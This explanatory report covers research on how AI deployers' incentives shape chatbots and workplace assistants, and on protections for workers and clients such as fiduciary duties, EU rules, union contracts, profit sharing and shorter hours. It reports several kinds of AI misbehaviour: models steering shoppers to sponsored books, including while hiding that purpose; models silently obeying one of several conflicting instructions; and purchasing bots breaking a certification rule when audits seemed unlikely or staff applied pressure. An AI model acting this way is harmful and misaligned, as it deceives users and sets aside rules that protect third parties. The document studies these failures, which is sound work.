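In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

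| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

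Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and most people fell into this group. When the chatbot persuaded without labels, only 22.3% of people noticed any steering, though those who did could usually name the right books.

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so about 20% of people should have picked one without any promotion. By Qiu and Mei's definition, the persuasive chatbot's influence was therefore about 41 percentage points, and the search page's was about two. Telling the model to hide its purpose halved its influence, to about 21 points.

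The label reduced sponsored choices by a surprisingly small 5.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. If a retailer earned $2 more on each sponsored book, the openly labelled chatbot would earn it about $66 more per 100 shoppers than the search page, and the secretive one about $37 more. A retailer with these results would have no financial reason to hide the sponsorship, and a law requiring labels would cost it little.

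The five models did not differ significantly in any of these conditions. All five promoted books effectively when a deployer asked them to, whatever their developers' policies on advertising.

The harm to shoppers is less certain. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. People also valued their choices about equally in every condition, with between 30% and 39% keeping the book when they could swap it for $1. That share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups after people learned which books were sponsored. A real retailer would promote whatever earned it the most, which might suit shoppers less well than a random book. People may also not think for long about a purchase as cheap as a book, so the effect could be smaller for a car or an insurance policy.

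Experiments by Tang and colleagues (2025) and others, cited by Qiu and Mei, suggest that users often miss advertisements woven into a chatbot's answer and can find such answers at least as helpful as answers without them. Qiu and Mei also cite Allouah and colleagues (2026), who found that sellers could gain market share among AI shopping agents by rewriting their product descriptions. Here the influence comes from a seller, and the deployer and the user may both be unaware of it.

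A user can't easily detect steering by asking the same question again, because ordinary answers vary too. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted 117 real shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, using both the public websites and the APIs where possible. They collected 1,536 responses. On the websites, ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person in 79% of the answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the service, repeating the question changed whether the answer called some product the best.

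This audit provides evidence about how confident and changeable the advice is, but not about whether anyone paid for it, because it did not test advertising or hidden instructions. It also shows that outsiders can't check a deployed chatbot just by querying the model behind it. When the researchers sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and API moments apart, the two answers shared only 12% of their source websites on average. A consumer group that wanted to know how a retailer's bot handles refunds would have to question that bot many times.

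*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examines the opposite complaint, that general assistants are too reluctant to close a sale. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that monitors how brands appear in AI answers, but argues that this reluctance is probably good for buyers. In 279 older chatbot conversations that began with a request for buying advice, none of the first replies contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". This count doesn't measure sales, and most of those users weren't on a shop's website.

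Tannenbaum also gave a small model, GPT-5-nano, the same invented product scenarios under two system prompts, one for a truthful general assistant and one for a responsible sales representative. Five scenarios produced a complete pair of answers. The sales prompt led to a concrete next step in all five, while the general prompt did so in two. Each prompt produced a clearly correct product choice in only three, and some answers included offers the scenario didn't support. Five pairs are far too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how a deployer can redirect a model with a one-paragraph prompt without improving its advice.

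These studies all concern recommending or selling products, so they don't show how an employer's assistant would treat a clerk or how a scribe would choose a billing code. A shopper can ignore a recommendation they distrust, but a clerk can't ignore a report that has gone to a manager, and a patient may never learn which code the scribe suggested. Models might also be more cautious with false medical records than with enthusiastic book reviews, since OpenAI's root rules cover breaking the law.

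### When instructions conflict

The hierarchies depend on a model's ability to identify where each instruction came from and rank the instructions correctly. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests this ability with WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 scenarios. Each scenario has up to five conflicting instructions, from the deployer, a configuration file, the user, a tool and a saved note. In one scenario, each of the five instructions calls for different capitalization and punctuation of the same names. A program checks which instruction the model's answer followed.

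The study tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from three families: Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It ran the Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

Models did not reliably follow a deployer's instruction that came first, in the system prompt, when later instructions conflicted with it. Every Qwen model followed it in fewer than half of these conflicts, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model without reasoning did so in only about 6%. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, followed it in most conflicts when they acted. In tasks that required using a tool or saving a file, all 14 models followed the deployer's text less often when it was in the system prompt than when the same labelled text came first in an ordinary user message.

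The order of instructions often mattered more than their source. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%.

Some models follow whichever instruction they read last. This can help users, because their messages come after the system prompt. A customer could override an instruction to discourage refunds just by asking for something else. But users could also override instructions that protect people. An employer might tell an assistant never to reveal one clerk's medical leave to another, and such a model could reveal it to the first colleague who asks.

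Models also almost never mentioned the conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies to two-way conflicts for words that flagged or hedged the contradiction. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, such words appeared in at most 2.92% for any model. A keyword search could miss unusual phrasing, but probably not enough to change the finding. A clerk whose request was set aside in favor of the employer's instruction usually would not learn this from the reply.

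These conflicts were about file names, formats, the order of steps, which tool to use and whether to carry out a restricted action. None set a deployer's financial interest against a user's. A model that chooses a punctuation style without mentioning the conflict might still tell the user about a conflict over a refund. The models were also fairly small, with at most 122 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may follow a hierarchy more consistently.

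### A purchasing bot under pressure

Okamoto and colleagues ran an experiment in a setting closer to a workplace. They set up each of twelve models as a purchasing bot in a simulated company's chat system, with instructions to keep costs down. A note from the legal department in the system prompt described an environmental regulation for purchases over $1,000. The bot then had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest charged $2,800 but lacked the environmental certificate. The cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver.

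When the note only required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. When it also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%. If the chance of an audit were one in ten, the expected fine would be $240 and the saving $2,400, so a model that only compares costs would break the rule.

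Pressure from people at the company also caused large failures. Models dropped the rule when a manager authorised an exception, when the board had a cost-cutting policy, or when an employee mentioned a deadline or a tight budget. But an employee could sometimes persuade a bot that had picked an uncertified supplier to choose a certified one. Governance rules in the system prompt reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

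This resembles the clinic's scribe in some ways. A billing rule protects someone outside the conversation, the people in the conversation can save or earn money by bending the rule, and audits are rare. If a scribe's model responds as Gemini 3 Flash did, telling it that insurers seldom check could make its notes less accurate, even if nobody instructs it to upcode. But choosing a toner supplier differs from writing a false medical record, and Okamoto and colleagues did not test billing, refunds or the monitoring of workers. The twelve models they tested also did not include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's main commercial ones.

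In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the bot's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. A company that read those explanations could have caught most of the violations. But the explanations are in the deployer's logs, and a deployer that saved $2,400 on toner may have little incentive to read them.

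## Proposals to protect workers and clients from the deployer's incentives

Rules about an AI system's instructions can stop a chatbot from misleading a policyholder, but they seldom determine who benefits when a clerk saves six minutes on each file. Some proposals therefore change whose interests the system must serve. Others divide the saved time or money directly, through union contracts, profit sharing or shorter hours.

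### Whose interests should the system serve?

The simplest proposal is for an AI system to do whatever the deployer asks within the law. The deployer pays for the system and answers for its mistakes, as Air Canada did. This leaves legislators, rather than AI companies, to decide what employers and shops may do. Clients also know roughly what kind of help to expect, since nobody expects an insurer's clerk to act as their lawyer. But much of the conduct that harms workers and clients is lawful. An insurer may usually raise a quota, and a retailer may make customers request refunds through a slow phone line. Human staff soften such instructions. For example, a clerk told to discourage claims can quietly help someone who deserves the money. Replacing staff with a model that always follows its instructions removes that protection.

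OpenAI and Anthropic already go further by giving users minimum protections that a deployer's instructions can't override. These protections can be the same for every deployer, and users don't have to prove anything to benefit from them. However, a deployer can respect them and still gain at users' expense. For example, if the insurer's own software calculates each clerk's pace, a rule about what the model may tell clerks doesn't affect that calculation.

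A fiduciary duty would demand more, because a fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, must put another person's interests first in the matters that person entrusts to them, and a court can hold them liable for failing to. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argue that the companies behind AI assistants should owe users such a duty. The legal scholars Khan and Pozen objected in 2019 to treating digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. According to Lange's summary, they argued that the platforms' conflicts of interest are structural, that the duty would be hard to enforce at the platforms' scale, and that the label might crowd out stronger measures.

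Finally, workers and clients could help write the instructions. Clerks know which files are hard, so they could explain why a report on individual speed would mislead a manager. But representatives mostly bargain for the people who chose them, and clerks, who share a workplace and sometimes a union, can choose representatives more easily than policyholders who have never met. The clerks and the insurer could easily agree on instructions that suit them both but leave policyholders waiting.

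The four positions lead to different results for two instructions a deployer might give.

| Position | "Send managers each clerk's time per file" | "Offer store credit before a refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the deployer within the law | Sends the times wherever monitoring is lawful | Repeats the offer as often as consumer law allows |
| Keep to a floor of user protections | Sends the times, but doesn't deny it to a clerk who asks | Makes the offer, then tells the customer where to get a refund |
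| Owe users a fiduciary duty | Unclear, because employers don't normally owe workers this duty | Mentions the refund first if that suits the customer better |
| Let workers and clients help set the instructions | Might send only team averages | Might make the offer once |

### How the fiduciary argument works

Lange starts with people who use an AI assistant for months. The company behind it keeps making choices that affect their time, attention and judgement. They can't protect themselves, because they can't see the company's training data, tests or planned changes. They also come to rely on the assistant as they share information with it and adapt it to their needs.

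Discretion over someone's welfare isn't enough to create a fiduciary duty. Employers have a lot of discretion over their workers' welfare, and Lange points out that employment is not a fiduciary relationship. A fiduciary duty also requires an undertaking, which is an express or implied promise to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Lange argues that a company makes this promise when it designs its assistant to come across as attentive and concerned for the user, and that small print disowning the promise doesn't cancel it.

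Erickson reaches a similar conclusion from the humanlike way these systems talk, arguing that a company that designs an assistant to behave like an adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson rejects the objection that a hammer owes nobody loyalty, because a hammer doesn't build a relationship with its owner or give advice on every part of life.

Both arguments depend on how the system presents itself, which limits their reach. Lange looks at what an assistant is for, how much it invites people to disclose and how long the company expects them to use it. A general assistant that someone has consulted for months would qualify, but a bot that handles one refund probably wouldn't, and a retailer might make its bot blunter to avoid the duty. The clerks' assistant looks like a better candidate because they use it every day. But Lange's argument assumes that people use the system voluntarily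 and leaves employment unresolved.

Where the duty applies, it has four parts:

- *Loyalty* means not putting one's own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's.
- *Care* means making competent decisions and looking for harms that users can't see themselves.
- *Good faith* means using one's authority only for purposes that fit the relationship.
- *Candour* means telling users the facts they need to protect themselves.

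A company can breach a duty of loyalty without harming anyone. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture she profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary can't rely on a judgement that the trustee's own interest may have influenced. This rule matters most where harm is hard to prove. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuasive chatbot steered many shoppers to sponsored books, yet they valued their choices about as much as other shoppers did. A shopper who had to prove a loss would probably fail, but if the retailer owed her loyalty, she would only need to show that it had told the chatbot to put sales first.

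Loyalty allows a company to make a profit. Under Lange's account, a company has to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if neither is possible. An insurer can't eliminate its interest in paying less, but it could neutralise that interest by giving control of the assistant's instructions to a team with no payout targets and letting outsiders review the reasons for each change. If that failed, the insurer would have to stop using the assistant to advise on disputed claims.

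Erickson would also accept disclosure in some cases. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans. Lange regards the conflicts in commercial assistants as structural and prescribes changes inside the company instead of disclosure. Lange's view seems stronger for a policyholder in the middle of a claim, who can't do much with the knowledge that the adviser is biased.

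### Who owes the duty, and to whom

Erickson places the duty on the companies that design and deploy the AI system. Lange assigns it to whoever holds the relevant control, and companies that share control share the duties. In the claims office, the model's developer would be responsible for what it trained the model to pursue, and the insurer for the goals it wrote into the system prompt. This would help the doctor who dislikes how a scribe behaves and can't tell whether the clinic or the vendor is responsible, since neither could simply blame the other. Neither paper puts the duty on the AI system itself, which couldn't pay damages or reorganise a company.

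The duty of care requires a company to observe its users closely for slow-building harm, and Lange acknowledges that this gives the company more power over them. An insurer that monitored its clerks for signs of exhaustion, for example, would collect nearly the same data it needs to raise their quota.

Loyalty to one person can also mean disloyalty to another. Suppose a policyholder asks the insurer's assistant how long a clerk spent on a refused claim. The answer could expose a careless refusal, but it could also get the clerk disciplined for following a quota that left no time to read the claim. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. Human fiduciaries often avoid them by serving only one side, but an insurer that gave clerks and policyholders separate assistants would still control both. As a compromise, the assistant might tell the policyholder whether anyone opened the file,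 without naming the clerk or letting managers use the time spent as grounds for discipline. Somebody would have to negotiate those terms, because a general duty of loyalty doesn't specify them.

### What disclosure would reveal

If the law required the insurer to publish its entire system prompt, a policyholder might learn that the assistant has instructions not to discuss appeals, and could then ask a person about them. A clerk might learn that the assistant records time per file. But the prompt wouldn't show that separate software emails those times to a manager, that the manager plans to raise the quota in March, or how many claimants give up after talking to the assistant.

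A more useful notice would describe what the insurer records, who receives it, whether it affects pay or dismissal, and what help the assistant withholds. The insurer could reasonably keep its fraud checks secret, because publishing them would make them easier to evade.

Notices work best for people who can go elsewhere. A policyholder can't take last month's accident to a new insurer, and a clerk would have to quit their job. Even shoppers, who can easily choose something else, reacted little to the warning and labels in the e-book experiment. Lange notes that people forget the warnings they get at sign-up, or assume the current conversation is an exception.

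Unionised American workers who know about a tool often have no influence over it. In Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's survey of 1,634 union members for Equitable Growth, 49% said they understood how electronic tracking affected their job, and 38% said they had meaningful input into how technology was used at work. About a quarter understood the tools but had no say. Still, 72% of those who felt most sure they understood the tools reported having input, compared with 14% of those who felt least sure. This may be because information helps workers gain influence, or because workers with influence find out more.

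A notice can also help people who never read it, because a union can use it in bargaining and a regulator or journalist can compare it with what the system does.

### The EU's duty to inform workers

The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) lists allocating tasks, monitoring workers, evaluating performance and deciding on promotion or dismissal among the high-risk uses. An assistant that only drafts letters may therefore fall outside the rule, even if the employer raises workers' quotas because of it.

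This duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that received final approval in June postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot kept its August 2026 date, Forkast reports. A policyholder in the EU should therefore already know that the insurer's assistant is a machine, but may not know what the insurer has told it to do.

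Article 26 requires employers to tell workers that they will be "subject to the use" of the system. It doesn't mention disclosing instructions or targets, and it gives workers no veto. Deployers must also inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes another article that lets people seriously affected by such a decision ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation could be more useful to a clerk facing dismissal than the original notice, because it concerns something the clerk can contest.

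Older rights to information and consultation continue alongside the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92*. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Spanish employers already have to give workers' legal representatives information about algorithms, and that Portuguese employers have to give it to each affected worker.

### Union contracts on automated management

Union contracts can require an employer to give notice of a tool and can limit how the employer uses it. But the clauses in Hertel-Fernandez's survey would do little to give workers a share of a productivity gain. The survey covered six kinds of clause: notice, explanation, limits on data collection, access to data, correction of data, and disputes over decisions. None of them sets pay, staffing or pace, so even the 38% of members who reported at least one clause may have no claim on the time a tool saves.

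Most of those members reported only one or two clauses. Only 18% of all members had a right to an explanation of how the employer would use the data, and 12% could correct it. Clauses don't seem to have spread with generative AI. Among members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. The clauses also weren't concentrated where monitoring was most common. Retail workers, for example, report a lot of monitoring, but retail unions were among the least likely to have such clauses.

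Bargaining power seems to have had some effect. Members whose union had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause, and so were members whose union had invited them to bargaining sessions. These differences remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for sector and union, though unions that prepare for strikes probably differ in other ways too.

Contracts that do divide the gain specify an amount. Call-centre agreements that guarantee time between calls specify it in minutes, and the Lancashire spinning lists specified it in pay. A clause for the claims office could allow the quota to rise for only three of the six minutes a tool saves on each file. A clerk would then have 27 minutes per file, and the quota would rise from 16 files to just under 18 instead of 20.

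### Profit sharing and the case for keeping the gain

In a profit-sharing scheme, an employer pays staff a fixed fraction of profit on top of their wages. If ten clerks use the tool to handle 200 files, the insurer gains $600 a day, and a 20% share gives each clerk $12 a day. If the insurer keeps only eight clerks, the gain is $320 and each gets $8, while the two who left get nothing. A company-wide share would at least reach new and lower-paid staff. In the patent study by Kline and colleagues, where firms raised pay at their own discretion, these staff gained nothing measurable.

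The scheme gives each clerk little reason to hurry. An extra file adds $19 to profit after the vendor's fee, and each of the ten clerks receives 38 cents of that. But wrongly refusing a $500 claim adds $500 to profit and pays every clerk $10. A scheme based on total profit would give clerks a financial reason to refuse claims. Basing it on the cost of handling files would avoid this, provided the insurer also checked refusals.

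Some large employers are discussing how to share AI gains but have made few firm commitments. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Companies are cashing in on AI productivity gains* that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb is exploring a formula for splitting the gains. Its chief people officer, Amanda Poole, asked how much of a 20% gain the company should take and how much it should give back, and said the company had not solved the problem. The job site Indeed says AI saves its employees six hours a week, which it wants them to spend on creative thinking and innovation. Employees don't get those hours off, though they may enjoy the new work more.

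Employers also have good reasons to keep much of the gain. New tools cost money before they save any, as with the claims office's $80,000 for training and new systems. A company that expected to give away all the later savings would have little reason to take the risk. Clients have a claim as well. The $320 daily gain could give each of the eight clerks $40 a day or take $2 off each of 160 files, and some of those policyholders are poorer than the clerks. If rivals cut their prices, an insurer that gave the whole gain to its staff could lose the business that pays them.

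This case is convincing only if the employer invests the money or lowers its prices. An insurer without serious rivals can promise both and pay its shareholders instead. An agreement could allow for the risk by letting the employer keep the whole gain until it has recovered the $80,000, then dividing any later gains.

### Trials of shorter hours at full pay

Shorter hours at full pay give workers the gain as free time. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* (Armitage, Souter and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model for a four-day week as "100–80–100", meaning full output in 80% of the hours for full pay. Output per hour then has to rise by 25%, as it does when the clerks finish 160 files in 6.4 hours and go home. Workers accept a faster pace or a better method in return for a day off.

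The largest study of the four-day week is *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being*, by Fan, Schor and colleagues. It followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. The organisations reorganised their work, then tried a four-day week for six months. Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale, but barely changed among 285 employees at 12 comparison companies (Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* gives the scores). Job satisfaction and mental and physical health also improved. Fan told Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* that the team had wondered whether people would rush to fit everything in and feel worse, but stress fell.

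*Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that employees cut their week by about five hours on average, less than a full eight-hour day. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate the benefits, because companies volunteered for the trial. Employees also rated their own health and presumably wanted to keep the day off. A reviewer of an earlier version, which had no comparison companies, doubted that working smarter could make up for eight lost hours, especially in jobs such as health care, and asked whether companies had hired extra staff (*Peer Review File*, Nature Human Behaviour).

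*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of shorter hours at full pay. Work–life balance improved in all 11 results on it, mental health in 9 of 11 and general health in 7 of 12. The trials differed greatly in design and in who paid for them.

| Trial | Planned weekly hours | Comparison | Outside money for extra staff | Afterwards |
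|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, public workplaces, 2005–2006 | 39 to about 29 | Random choice of workplaces | Yes | Ended |
| Iceland, public workplaces, 2015–2020 | 40 to 35 or 36 | Workplaces with unchanged hours | No | Union agreements on shorter hours covered 86% of the workforce by 2021 |
| UK, 61 organisations, 2022 | 40 to 32 | None | No | 92% continued, 30% permanently |
| Portugal, 41 organisations, 2023 | 41 to 36.5 on average | 14 other companies | No | 50% adopted it, 40% extended the trial, 10% went back |

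The Swedish trial has the strongest design. Participants on shorter hours, who included call-centre staff, slept better and felt less stressed than colleagues on normal hours. But public money paid for replacement staff, so the trial doesn't show whether employers could afford shorter hours themselves.

The trials without that money provide some evidence on cost. Armitage and colleagues report that revenue stayed stable in the British trial and staff turnover fell by 57%. A German trial found no significant change in revenue or profit. At an English council, 22 of 24 performance measures held steady or improved, and the council saved a net £371,500 in a year. Employers who thought a shorter week would damage their business probably didn't volunteer.

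The clerks' short day leaves the insurer $160 a day worse off than without the tool, or $40,000 over 250 working days. Lower turnover could cover much of that. Suppose three of the ten clerks normally leave each year, and each costs three to four months' pay to replace, as in the call-centre survey. A 57% fall in departures would then save about $26,000 to $34,000. Even so, cutting two posts would leave the insurer about $86,000 to $94,000 a year better off than the short day would, so it would need a reason other than its margin to choose the short day. Forecasts that AI by itself will bring a two- or three-day week therefore look doubtful. Schawbel (2026), who has studied the four-day week for years, also rejects them in *AI will not give you Fridays off*.

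A law can impose shorter hours on every employer, as France did when it cut the standard week from 39 to 35 hours with monthly pay unchanged. Larger firms had until 2000 to comply and smaller ones until 2002. Salvador (2026), in *France's shorter working week raised productivity without adding jobs at firms*, describes a study by Carry, Montialoux and colleagues. They estimate that firms' total hours fell by 6%, while the value they added fell by only 1%, and that productivity rose by 2% after adjustment for changes in workers' skills. In studies covered by Utzet and colleagues, young women rated their health better after the reform, but young men rated theirs worse.

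Higher productivity covered only part of the cost of the French reform. The government also cut payroll taxes, and Carry and colleagues estimate that employment would have fallen by 3.8% without those cuts. Taxpayers therefore paid for part of the free time that workers gained.
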